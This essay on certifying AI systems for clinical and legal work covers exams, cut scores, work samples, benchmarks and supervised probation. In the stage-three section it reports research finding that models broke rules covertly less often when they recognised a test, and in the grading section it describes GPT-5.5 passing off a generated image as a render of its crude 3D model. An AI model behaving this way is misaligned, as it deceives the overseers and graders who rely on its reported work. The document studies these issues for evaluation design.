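Another check is to change a question without changing what it tests, for example by rewording it, reordering the options, adding an irrelevant detail or replacing the correct option with "none of the above". Someone who understands the subject should lose few marks. All the systems that Wu and colleagues tested did worse after such changes. Those systems date from 2025, and newer ones may lose fewer marks, but a certifier can measure the loss for each candidate.

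Suppose a system answers 500 questions in both their original and altered forms. It gets 30 right only in the original form and 10 right only in the altered form, so its score falls by 20 questions, or 4 percentage points. Because each question serves as its own comparison, the margin of error is fairly small:

standard error = √[(30 + 10) − (30 − 10)²/500] / 500 ≈ 1.25 percentage points

The 95% interval for the drop is about 1.5 to 6.5 points. The certifier should use the lower score, since real patients will not use the examiner's wording. It should also read the 30 questions that the system got wrong only after the change, because they may have something in common.

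### Writing the questions

An exam's content should come from the job analysis. A *blueprint* sets how many questions each part of the job gets. Here is an illustrative blueprint for a 200-question exam on prescription renewals.

| Subject | Questions | Critical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions and allergies | 50 | 10 |
| Side effects and warning signs, in patients' own words | 50 | 10 |
| Blood tests that each drug needs | 40 | 8 |
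| Doses and matching prescriptions | 20 | 2 |
| Pregnancy, new diagnoses and hospital stays | 20 | 4 |
| When to renew, refuse or hand over | 20 | 6 |

A tenth of the questions cover pregnancy and new diagnoses. Few requests involve these, but an error there could do serious harm. The last group must include requests that are safe to renew, because otherwise a system could score well by handing over every request.

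Most questions should require a written answer, so that graders can spot omissions. Written answers take longer to mark, and graders disagree on them. For the new American bar exam, the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) uses double grading and a process for reconciling differences. A certifier could do the same with physicians as graders, and use software only for the kinds of answers on which its marks have closely matched theirs.

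The questions also need to be new and private. Published questions, or close copies of them, may have been in a model's training data. Once a system has answered a question over a developer's connection, the developer can read it in the logs, so each attempt needs new questions.

A developer can benefit from repeated attempts even when the questions are new each time. If the pass mark is 152 out of 200 and a system scores 142 on average, it has about a 1 in 15 chance of passing any one version of the exam by luck. Over 20 attempts, its chance of passing at least once is about 75%. A certifier should limit the number of attempts and publish how many each system needed.

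### Repeated runs and critical questions

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the certifier should ask each question several times. If the results of different runs correlate at .8, then by the formula for copies of one system, ten runs of one question are worth only about 1.2 questions (10 / (1 + 9 × .8)), so the extra runs hardly improve the estimate of what the system knows. They are useful mainly for finding occasional mistakes.

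Such mistakes matter most on critical questions, where one wrong answer fails the candidate. An example is a question about a patient on apixaban who mentions black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding. If the exam were graded only by average score, a candidate who got this question wrong and the other 199 right would score 99.5%.

The number of critical questions and runs determines how strict the rule is. The blueprint has 40 critical questions, so asking each of them ten times produces 400 answers. If p is the chance of a mistake on each answer, and mistakes are independent, the system fails with probability

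1 − (1 − p)<sup>400</sup>

A system that makes one mistake in 100 answers fails the exam 98% of the time. At one in 1,000 it fails 33% of the time, and at one in 10,000 only 4%. If each question were run only once, the system that makes one mistake in 100 would pass about two times in three. Mistakes tend to cluster on particular questions, so these figures are only a guide.

Because one wrong answer to a critical question fails the system, every critical question must have an answer that competent clinicians agree on. Several physicians should answer each one independently before the certifier uses it. If any of them disagree for a good reason, the question should count towards the average score instead.

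### Setting the cut score

The *Angoff method* is a common way to set the cut score. A panel of experts agrees on a description of a borderline candidate, someone just competent enough to do the job. For each question, every expert estimates the chance that such a candidate would answer correctly. The sum of an expert's estimates is that expert's proposed cut score, and the exam's cut score is the average of these proposals.

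Here are invented estimates from three physicians for three questions about apixaban.

| Question | Physician A | Physician B | Physician C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which common painkillers add to the risk of bleeding? | .95 | .90 | .85 | .90 |
| What dose suits an 82-year-old with atrial fibrillation who weighs 55 kg? | .75 | .65 | .70 | .70 |
| How does the antibiotic rifampicin affect the drug? | .50 | .40 | .60 | .50 |

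The averages add up to 2.1, so the panel expects a borderline clinician to get about two of these three questions right.

Suppose ten physicians do this for all 200 questions, and their totals are 144, 146, 148, 150, 150, 152, 154, 156, 158 and 162. The average is 152, or 76%, and the standard deviation is 5.6, so the standard error of the average is 5.6/√10 ≈ 1.8. For a panel of ten, the 95% margin is 2.26 times the standard error, or about 4 questions. Another panel of equally qualified physicians could reasonably have chosen any cut score from 148 to 156.

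The system's own score is less certain than the cut score. A system that would get 76% of all such questions right has a standard error of

√(.76 × .24 / 200) ≈ .030

which is 6 questions in 200. It could easily score anywhere from 140 to 164. (This overstates the problem slightly, because the panel would also set a lower cut score for a harder set of questions.) If a false pass is the worse mistake, the certifier can require a margin of safety. To be about 95% confident that a system really is above the standard, it would have to demand a score of about 162. Writing more questions would reduce this margin much more than recruiting more physicians.

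A panel's pass mark is only a recommendation. For the new bar exam, NCBE (2026) has published a recommended range, and each state chooses its own mark. The Bar Examiner's *The Testing Column* (2026) introduces a long report on how NCBE developed and validated the exam. The report came out two months before the first sitting, when nobody could have known how well people who passed would practise law.

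The Angoff method has a further weakness when the candidate is an AI system. The physicians imagine a borderline person when they set the cut score, and a system with the same score may not have the same competence. If nearly every serious candidate scores above 95%, a cut score of 76% will screen out almost none of them. Most of those who fail will then fail on the critical questions or the altered versions.

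### What a pass is worth

A system needs the knowledge an exam tests, but it also needs other skills, so a fail is much more informative than a pass.

Suppose 100 systems apply and 30 are unfit for the role. Twelve of the unfit systems fail the exam because they lack the necessary knowledge, and 4 of the 70 fit ones fail by bad luck. Of the 16 systems that fail, 12 (75%) are unfit. Of the 84 that pass, 18 are unfit, so passing lowers the probability that a system is unfit only from 30% to about 21%.

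The exam is still worth running with these numbers. It removes 12 unfit systems before any physician has to grade a realistic case and before any patient is at risk, and the developers of the 4 fit systems that fail can apply again. But one in five of the systems that pass is unfit, so a certifier could not responsibly let a system work unsupervised based on the exam alone. A longer exam would not solve this, because it would only measure the same knowledge more precisely, and the 18 unfit systems that pass already have that knowledge.

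## Stage two: the work sample

The 18 unfit systems that pass the exam in that example have some weakness other than a lack of knowledge. They may misread a faded label, for instance, or fail to notice that a patient has answered a different question from the one on the screen. A work sample can expose some of these weaknesses before any patient is at risk. Among people, though, work sample scores correlate with job performance at only about .33, and a carelessly built sample could easily be less predictive.

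### Building the sample

The tasks should come from real files. For the prescription system, the certifier would take past renewal requests and remove whatever identifies the patient, but keep the blurred photographs and contradictory answers and not fill in missing lab results.

Tidying the files makes the work sample easier than the real job. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on OpenAI's set of professional tasks by cutting the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the attached files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

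Each file should also stop at the moment of the decision, because later notes can give away the answer. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, found that about 5% of GDPval tasks are written as of a date that has since passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which a model with web access can now look up.

The certifier must then choose how many tasks of each kind to include. Suppose that 5% of renewal requests are high-risk, for example because the patient takes a blood thinner. A random draw of 300 requests would contain about 15 of these, too few to judge how well the system handles them. It is better to draw 200 routine requests and 100 high-risk ones, and to give each group its real weight when calculating the average. If the system makes 2 serious errors in the first group (1%) and 12 in the second (12%), its estimated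 error rate in ordinary work is

.95 × 1% + .05 × 12% ≈ 1.6%

The unweighted rate, 14 errors in 300 or 4.7%, would make the system look three times as bad as it is. But the 1.6% average hides the 12% rate, so a certifier with these results might reasonably certify the system for routine requests only.

The professionals used for comparison should do the same tasks with the same files and tools, preferably without knowing it is a test. In the first comparison of lawyers and legal software by the testing company Vals AI, the lawyers received the tasks as ordinary client requests and did not know they were part of a study, according to LawNext's *Legal AI tools show promise in first of its kind benchmark* (2025). Their results should therefore be closer to typical performance than those of volunteers trying to beat a machine.

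Graders should not know who did the work, but removing the names may not be enough. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A certifier can hide most such clues by requiring every answer in the same format, which is easy for a decision about a prescription but much harder for a legal brief.

### Patients played by actors

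Old files contain no answers to questions the original clinician didn't ask. If the clinician never asked about black stools, for example, nobody knows what the patient would have told a system that did.

Medical schools have long used actors to give every candidate the same patient history. In an objective structured clinical examination, which Ronald Harden and colleagues introduced in Dundee in the 1970s, candidates move through a series of short stations. At many of them, an actor plays the patient while an examiner marks the encounter against a fixed scheme.

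The exam uses many short stations because someone who handles chest pain well may handle a confused elderly patient badly. If scores on any two stations correlate at only .2, the formula for averaging several raters gives 16 stations together a reliability of 16 × .2 / (1 + 15 × .2) = .80.

Using actors does not guarantee a useful test, as the mixed results of the Canadian practical exam showed. The US licensing exam had a similar part, which nearly all American graduates passed. The exam's owners suspended that part during the pandemic and dropped it in 2021.

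Actors are well suited to testing AI systems because an actor can mention a second drug in passing, as a real patient might. The cost is also modest, since 300 conversations of ten minutes each take 50 hours of actors' time. Software that plays the patient costs less, but in the Oxford-led study its results did not match those of real people.

Google researchers reported the best-known trial of this kind in *Nature* in 2025. Their system, AMIE, and 20 primary care physicians held text conversations with actors who played patients in 159 scenarios. The actors did not know whether they were talking to AMIE or a physician. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

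That result is striking, even though AMIE ran on a model that is now several generations old. But the physicians had to work through an unfamiliar chat window. In an ordinary clinic, they would have had medical records and could have seen and examined the patient.

### Microsoft's diagnostic study

The largest recent result in clinical work comes from a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) gives the share of correct diagnoses.

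| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The method first appeared in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which turned 304 of the journal's published cases into interactive ones. A second language model was given the case file and released a finding only when the candidate requested it. This is a better test than a written summary because the candidate has to decide which findings to request.

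The physicians' working conditions made a large difference to how the result looked. In the 2025 version, MAI-DxO diagnosed 85% of cases and the physicians 19.9%, but The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that the researchers had barred the physicians from using search engines, textbooks and colleagues. In the 2026 study, the physicians had reference materials and diagnosed 36%, and the AI's lead shrank from more than four to one to a little over two to one. Other things may have changed between the two versions, so the rise in the physicians' score doesn't measure the effect of reference materials alone.

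The emergency cases are more relevant to a certifier than the very hard ones. A generalist would normally send a very hard case to a specialist, so a low score on those cases is a poor measure of ordinary competence. The AI's lead on the emergency cases is smaller but still large, at 33 percentage points. A certifier could take this as good evidence that the system diagnoses well from information it has asked for, at least when a cooperative program supplies the answers. But renewing prescriptions is a different job, with a different mix of patients and far more cases where nothing is wrong.

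### Lawyers and legal software

Tests of legal work have given less consistent results, partly because they measured different things. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 questions to commercial legal research tools, which gave false or falsely supported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. A correct statement of the law still counted as an error if the cited case did not support it. The researchers did not give lawyers the same questions, so the study does not show whether a lawyer would have done better.

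Vals AI's reports do compare AI products with lawyers. In the first, from February 2025, lawyers scored 70.1% on multi-step research in company filings, while the only product that attempted the task scored 55.2% (Artificial Lawyer, *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025).

For the October 2025 report, practising lawyers and four AI tools answered 200 legal research questions. Graders scored each answer on its accuracy, the quality of its sources and whether it was ready to send to a client (Scott, 2025, *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*). The AI tools' average score was higher than the lawyers' on 150 of the questions, and their average lead on those questions was 31 percentage points (Vals AI, *Industry Reports*).

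The practice of scoring accuracy and sources separately is worth copying. On one question about the laws of all 50 states, both the lawyers and ChatGPT answered correctly and completely but cited only a few public sources. With a single score, readers would miss that weakness in sourcing, which matters if someone has to defend the answer in court.

Voluntary participation weakens both reports. LexisNexis withdrew from the first. A major vendor took part in the second and then did not want its results made public, according to Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published.. ‘The Big Players Didn’t Play’*. If companies can see their scores before deciding whether to publish them, the published average will be too high. A certifier should require every candidate to agree to publication before the test begins.

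Newer systems do better on longer tasks. APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, covers corporate law, investment banking and consulting, and includes irrelevant files with each task. The top score was 30% in February 2026 and has since reached 75.5% on a revised version, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. The revision makes the two scores hard to compare exactly, but it alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

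### Two tests of real work

In October 2025, two tests of professional work gave seemingly contradictory results. On GDPval, experts judged the best model's work at least as good as a professional's in nearly half of comparisons. On the *Remote Labor Index*, introduced that month by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), the best AI agent matched the professional on one project in 40.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
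|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them, based on their own work | Mostly projects that freelancers had completed for clients |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 in 44 occupations | 240 in 23 categories of freelance work |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, floor plans, audio |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What judges decide | Which of the unlabelled pieces of work is better | Whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's |
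| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later best score | 74% (February 2026) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

The kind of output probably explains most of the gap. More than half of GDPval's tasks require research, and the output is usually text or an office file, which language models handle well. The Remote Labor Index favours work that judges can assess by looking or listening, and models were much weaker at such work in 2025. Some delivered 8 seconds of video when the client had asked for 8 minutes, or drew childlike pictures from basic shapes.

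Project length seems to matter less than one would expect. Models did worse on GDPval tasks that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports no such pattern on the Remote Labor Index. Models still could not do some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, yet they finished in minutes some jobs that take people much longer.

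The test setup also held the early scores down. Brand and Burnham report that the first Remote Labor Index trials gave the models one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By mid-2026, each model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. With that setup, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) says that in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

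GDPval was already close to its ceiling in February, when GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74%, and today's best models would almost certainly score higher. A widely used independent version of the test doesn't show how much higher, because it ranks models only against one another, not against the professionals' work.

Both tests are useful for tracking progress, but a certifier should not rely on either test's scores to certify a system. A debt-recovery system produces text, so GDPval is the closer match, but none of GDPval's scores come from small debt claims handled with Garfield's tools. If a model earned its Remote Labor Index score with 24 hours and a second agent checking its work, that score measures a different product from the one a clinic or law firm will run.

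### Partial credit and worst errors

A benchmark that gives partial credit can make unfinished work look nearly good enough. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested in a later round, including those two, reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

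A system can meet most of a task's requirements and still rarely complete the whole task. If a task has 20 requirements and a system meets each of them 90% of the time, independently, it completes the whole task only about 12% of the time (.90<sup>20</sup>). The same effect helps explain the low scores on Harvey's legal benchmark.

The appropriate score depends on who receives the work. A solicitor who checks a draft claim can use one that is 90% right, but a pharmacy cannot use a prescription renewal that has the right drug and the wrong dose. The certifier should therefore count only complete successes for tasks that the system will do alone.

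Average quality can also hide the most serious errors. Patwardhan and colleagues asked a second group of experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. The experts most often rated it acceptable but weaker, so many of these losses would have done no harm. But about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category for work that is harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a mistaken diagnosis. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%, and 3% of that is nearly 2% of all its work. The true figure could be higher if some of the winning work contained dangerous mistakes that the first group of graders missed.

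Nobody rated the professionals' losing work in the same way, so their catastrophic rate is unknown. A certifier could measure it with little extra effort by asking graders to judge both the quality of every piece of work, by professionals and AI systems alike, and whether it could cause serious harm.

Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index lets the system ask the client questions; the system receives one set of instructions and returns one set of files. This format overstates the ability of a system that guesses well and gives no credit to one that would have asked which of two invoices was correct. Asking questions is a large part of handling prescription renewals, so a single-reply test would leave out much of what the certifier needs to see.

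### Human and AI graders

Expert grading is slow. GDPval's graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess a piece of work for the first time, and two experts still gave the same verdict only 71% of the time. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than they agreed with each other.

Results from the Remote Labor Index suggest more caution. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept the work. It tuned the judge on older models to match the human judges' acceptance rate of 3.3%, then applied it to two newer models.

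| Model | Human judges accepted | AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of .90. This makes it useful to a developer who wants to know whether a new version is an improvement, but much less useful to a certifier, who needs an accurate error rate.

One project shows how the mistake can arise. GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with a realistic picture of it. The 3D model was crude, but GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the model. A grader would have to open the 3D file to discover this. Errors like this become harder to spot as systems get better at making bad work look good, so certifiers should recheck any AI grader against human grades for each new system.

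High agreement among human judges can mislead too. Three judges assessed each project in the Remote Labor Index, and their agreement rate was 94.4%. But the AI systems at the time failed almost every project, and two judges who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94.2% of the time. The figure shows that judges can recognise a corrupted file or a missing video, but they may not agree about work of borderline quality, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex. The judges also spent an average of only 11.4 minutes on each project, which may be too little time to find a well-hidden mistake.

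### How many tasks are enough

Suppose the certifier can accept a serious-error rate of 2% but not one of 5%. If it tests each system on 100 tasks and passes those that make no more than 2 serious errors, it will fail a system at the acceptable rate 32% of the time and pass one at the unacceptable rate 12% of the time.

A better test needs approximately

n = [1.645√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)) + 0.84√(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>))]² / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)²

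tasks, where p<sub>1</sub> is the unacceptable rate and p<sub>0</sub> the acceptable one. The 1.645 keeps the chance of passing the unacceptable system to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the acceptable system an 80% chance of passing. Here the result is

n = [1.645 × .218 + 0.84 × .140]² / .03² ≈ 250

A convenient version uses 300 tasks and allows at most 8 serious errors. The unacceptable system passes about 3% of the time and the acceptable one about 85%.

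This assumes that the judges make no mistakes. Suppose instead that a judge misses 20% of the serious errors and wrongly flags 2% of the sound decisions. The recorded error rates are then

- unacceptable system: .80 × 5% + .02 × 95% = 5.9%
- acceptable system: .80 × 2% + .02 × 98% ≈ 3.6%

The gap between the two systems has shrunk from 3 percentage points to 2.3, and the same formula now gives about 540 tasks, more than twice as many. Two judges of this kind would still agree on about 95% of decisions, so their agreement rate would not reveal the problem.

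Taking the majority verdict of three judges reduces the number to about 290 tasks if the judges' mistakes are independent, but that requires 870 assessments. Fewer assessments are needed if one judge assesses every task and a panel reviews only the flagged decisions, about 6 in every 100. If the panel clears every false alarm and confirms every real error, about 320 tasks are enough, and the panel reviews only about 20 of them.

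The panel never sees the errors that the first judge misses. To estimate how many there are, the certifier can add some files with known errors and count how many the judge finds. It should then lower the limit on recorded errors to allow for the missed ones, because a judge who misses a fifth of the errors makes every system look better than it is.

All this is practical for prescription renewals. If each request takes a physician five minutes, 320 requests take about 27 hours. At GDPval's 109 minutes each, 320 cases would take more than 580 hours. A certifier of legal work therefore has a strong reason to divide long cases into parts that judges can grade separately.

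Published tests are usually far too small to support a decision about one profession. GDPval has 30 tasks for most occupations, and a system with a serious-error rate of 5% would get through 30 tasks without a serious error about 21% of the time. In August 2026, Thomson Reuters described a review in which experienced attorneys judged its legal assistant on 50 complex tasks (Alexander, 2026, *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*). A system with a 5% serious-error rate would get through 50 tasks without a serious error about 8% of the time. The company was also testing its own product on its own benchmark.

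The calculation applies separately to each group the certifier wants a verdict on. A sample of 300 requests, 100 of them high-risk, can support a decision about the average, but 100 requests are too few to reliably distinguish a 5% rate from a 2% rate among high-risk patients.

### What a simulation leaves out

Even a test of 300 realistic tasks will probably miss a rare failure. If a system makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 requests, it has a 74% chance of completing the test without making that mistake. A clinic that handles 1,000 requests a week would see the mistake about once a week.

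Simulations also leave out work that is hard to put in a file. GDPval excludes tasks that need proprietary software or communication with other people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork and projects where the freelancer must deal with the client. A renewal service depends on such things. A pharmacist may call back about a dose, or the physician who should take over a difficult case may have 40 other cases waiting.

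Simulated patients also do not get better or worse afterwards. Microsoft's study scored the system's diagnoses, the evidence it requested and the estimated cost of its tests, but did not establish what would have happened to patients (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). The company plans a hospital study next.

Some systems may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, and the people who use them may too. An actor playing a patient follows a script and has nothing to gain from the result, but a real patient who has run out of blood pressure pills wants the prescription renewed and may well say that last month's blood test was fine when there was no test.

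## Stage three: designing a supervised probation

In 1988, Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli compared supermarket cashiers' speed in a test with their speed on ordinary shifts, as recorded by electronic tills. In the test, the researchers asked cashiers to ring up a standard load of groceries as quickly and accurately as they could. The two measures correlated at only about .15 among new cashiers and .3 among experienced ones, so many of the fastest cashiers in the test were unremarkable on the job.

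The test measured maximum performance, while the tills measured typical performance. People tend to perform at their maximum when they know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best, and can sustain the effort because the test is short. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested this explanation by having 138 students look up prices on retailers' websites for an hour and a half. Under maximum-performance conditions, the students tried harder, and their results depended more on knowledge and skill and less on effort.

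A language model doesn't get bored, so effort cannot explain a gap in the same way. But some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that models were less likely to break rules covertly when they recognised an evaluation. A gap can also have more mundane causes, such as a slow connection to the medical records or a company's switch to a cheaper model. A certifier can measure the gap only by watching the system do ordinary work.

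### How trainees earn independence

Many medical training programmes are built around *entrustable professional activities*, units of work that a supervisor can hand over once a trainee has shown the necessary competence. One example is taking a patient's history. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities*, an account of training for radiation technologists in Taiwan, sets out levels of entrustment for these activities.

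| Level | What the trainee may do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Observe only |
| 2a | Work together with a supervisor |
| 2b | Work alone while a supervisor stands by |
| 3a | Work at a distance from the supervisor, who checks everything |
| 3b | The same, but the supervisor checks only the key items |
| 3c | The same, but the supervisor checks key items only if needed |
| 4 | Work independently |
| 5 | Teach others |

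A trainee has a separate level of supervision for each activity, and may take histories alone while still needing close supervision for other activities. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* argues that the same should apply to AI systems, since a model can pass an exam and still fail when faced with local protocols or a patient's ambiguous story.

The weak point of a supervised probation is the decision to move someone up a level. *Ward rounds in internal medicine* reports that there is no gold standard for deciding when to entrust a task, and that there are few clear boundaries between levels. Day-to-day decisions are often implicit and guided by what the service needs, according to *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making*. A clinic short of physicians would be under the same pressure to stop checking an AI system, which is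 a good reason to write down the thresholds for moving up before the probation starts.

Oregon's supervised-practice route to a law licence depends less on one supervisor's impression. The state's supreme court approved it in November 2023, and applicants could choose it from May 2024, according to the Oregon State Bar's *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Provisional Licensee Frequently Asked Questions*. After 350 of the 675 required hours, a candidate must submit a halfway portfolio with at least three pieces of work. The bar examiners hold grading sessions about three months apart, so the process takes at least six months. The Oregon State Bar reports that every candidate so far has worked more than 675 hours while finishing the other requirements. Its *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Regulations for Portfolio Submission and Grading* (2025) provide for several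 examiners to take part in grading each candidate over time.

Lewis & Clark Law School's *The First Attorneys Licensed Through Oregon’s SPPE Program* reports that only five people were in the first group to earn licences this way, so it is too early to know how well they will practise. The programme's independent grading and its focus on the quality of the work rather than the hours are still worth copying.

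### Four stages for an AI system

Unlike a trainee, an AI system can start by deciding every request in parallel with the physician, without slowing anyone down or affecting any patient. A certifier can then reduce supervision in steps.

| Stage | What happens to the system's decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded but not used | A physician decides the request without seeing it, and experts later compare the two | Nobody learns how patients or pharmacists respond to it |
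| Approval before action | A physician approves, changes or rejects it before it reaches the pharmacy | Reviewers may approve without much thought |
| Review after action | It goes straight to the pharmacy, and a physician reviews it within a day | A mistake can reach the patient first |
| Random audit | It goes straight to the pharmacy, and a physician reviews a random sample | Most mistakes go unseen |

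The largest change comes between the second and third stages, when the system begins to act without a person approving each case. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, call this the delegation boundary. Their scale of clinical autonomy has five levels, from supplying information to managing care adaptively, and they assign a level to each task and action rather than to a whole product. The prescription system could therefore renew vitamin D with random audits while still needing approval to renew apixaban. Liu and Liu also treat greater autonomy as optional. A system that saves physicians time by drafting renewals might be worth keeping at the approval stage permanently.

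### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system handles n cases under review without a serious error. If its true error rate is p, and errors are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − .05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of .05, which is about −3.0.

| Cases without a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
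|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A run of 250 cases without an error is enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate much above 1%. Showing with the same confidence that a system makes fewer than one serious error in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases without one. At five minutes per case, a physician would need 2,500 hours to review them, which is more than a year of full-time work. The cases also have to come from a single version of the system.

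The upper bound on the true error rate rises with each serious error, to about 4.7/n after one error in n cases and 6.3/n after two. A system with two errors in 1,000 cases could therefore have a true rate of 0.63%. The bound for a subgroup depends only on the cases in that subgroup. If 5% of 30,000 requests are high-risk and the system makes no serious errors, the error rate among high-risk patients is probably below 3/1,500, or 0.2%.

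### A stopping rule

The 3/n rule assumes that the certifier chose n in advance. In practice, people watch the results as they come in and may be tempted to restart the count after each error, then promote the system once it handles 250 cases in a row without one. A system with an error rate of 1.2% has a 5% chance of completing such a run at the first attempt. But if the count restarts after each error, the system will complete one after about 1,600 cases on average.

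Abraham Wald, a statistician, worked out in the 1940s how to check results continuously without this problem. The certifier chooses an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, here 0.5% and 2%. A serious error is four times as likely from the unacceptable system, while a clean case is only slightly more likely from the acceptable one. In logarithms, one error outweighs about 91 clean cases:

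ln(.02/.005) / ln(.995/.98) ≈ 1.386 / .0152 ≈ 91

This leads to a rule that a clinic could keep on a whiteboard:

- The system starts at 0 points.
- It gains 1 point for each clean case and loses 91 for each serious error.
- At 190 points it moves to the next stage.
- At −148 points it stops.

The rule promotes a system after 190 cases with no errors, or after 281 clean cases if it has made one error. It stops a system that makes two errors in the first 36 cases. A system with the unacceptable error rate is promoted about 5% of the time, and one with the acceptable rate is stopped about 6% of the time. Reaching a decision takes about 300 cases on average for the acceptable system and 200 for the unacceptable one.

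These limits are reasonable for the first two stages, where a physician still decides each request or approves the system's decision. They should be stricter once the system acts without approval. If both error rates are set ten times lower, at 0.05% and 0.2%, the three point values become about ten times larger. It then takes about 2,000 cases to stop a system with the unacceptable rate, during which about four serious errors will have reached the pharmacy. A certifier who considers four errors too many should keep the system at the approval stage for longer.

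Some events should override the points. A single error that killed a patient, or easily could have, should stop the system until someone has explained the error. If the link to pharmacy records fails or no physician is available to take over difficult cases, the system should go back to needing approval before it acts, even if its record is perfect. Liu and Liu similarly propose withholding, downgrading or suspending a system's actions when the conditions that supported them no longer hold. If the model changes, the system should return to the first stage, where new mistakes can't hurt anyone.

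### A hundred patients in Boston

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center have tested AMIE, the system that did well with patient actors, on real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. It asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss. Each patient's clinician received the transcript and a summary.

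A physician watched every chat live and could interrupt for four reasons: a risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else, serious distress caused by the chat, potential clinical harm, or the patient's request to stop. After the first ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment to check that this supervision worked. AMIE also wrote treatment plans, which the researchers recorded but did not show to patients or clinicians. The study therefore combined live supervision of the conversation with a first-stage test of the treatment plans.

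The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but they spoke up three times, once because AMIE had placed a patient's past surgery in the future. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and ranked it first for 56%. Physicians who did not know the source of the treatment plans rated AMIE's about as appropriate and safe as the clinicians', but less practical and cost-effective.

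This is better evidence than a simulation can give, though 100 chats without a safety stop are compatible with a stop rate as high as 3%. Halfway through, the researchers replaced the underlying model with a faster one because responses were slow, so the study covers two products with about 50 chats each, and the rate for either could be as high as 6%. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. The comparison with clinicians was uneven, because they could examine the patient and had access to AMIE's list of diagnoses, although in 27% of the surveys they returned, they had not had a chance to look at the transcript or summary.

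### How supervision can mislead

A reviewer who sees hundreds of good decisions in a row will probably start to check less carefully. Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, asked whether it is fair to hold a physician responsible for missing an error when the AI "was right the last 20 times". Twenty correct decisions may be enough to create trust, even though they are compatible with an error rate of about 14%.

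Deference also makes the record look better. Suppose a system makes serious errors in 2% of cases. A reviewer who catches 80% of them records a rate of 1.6%. If the reviewer later catches only half, the recorded rate falls to 1%, and the system seems to have improved even though its error rate is still 2%. The 3/n bound also needs to be corrected for missed errors. If reviewers catch half the errors, 1,000 cases with no recorded errors give a bound of 3/500, or 0.6%.

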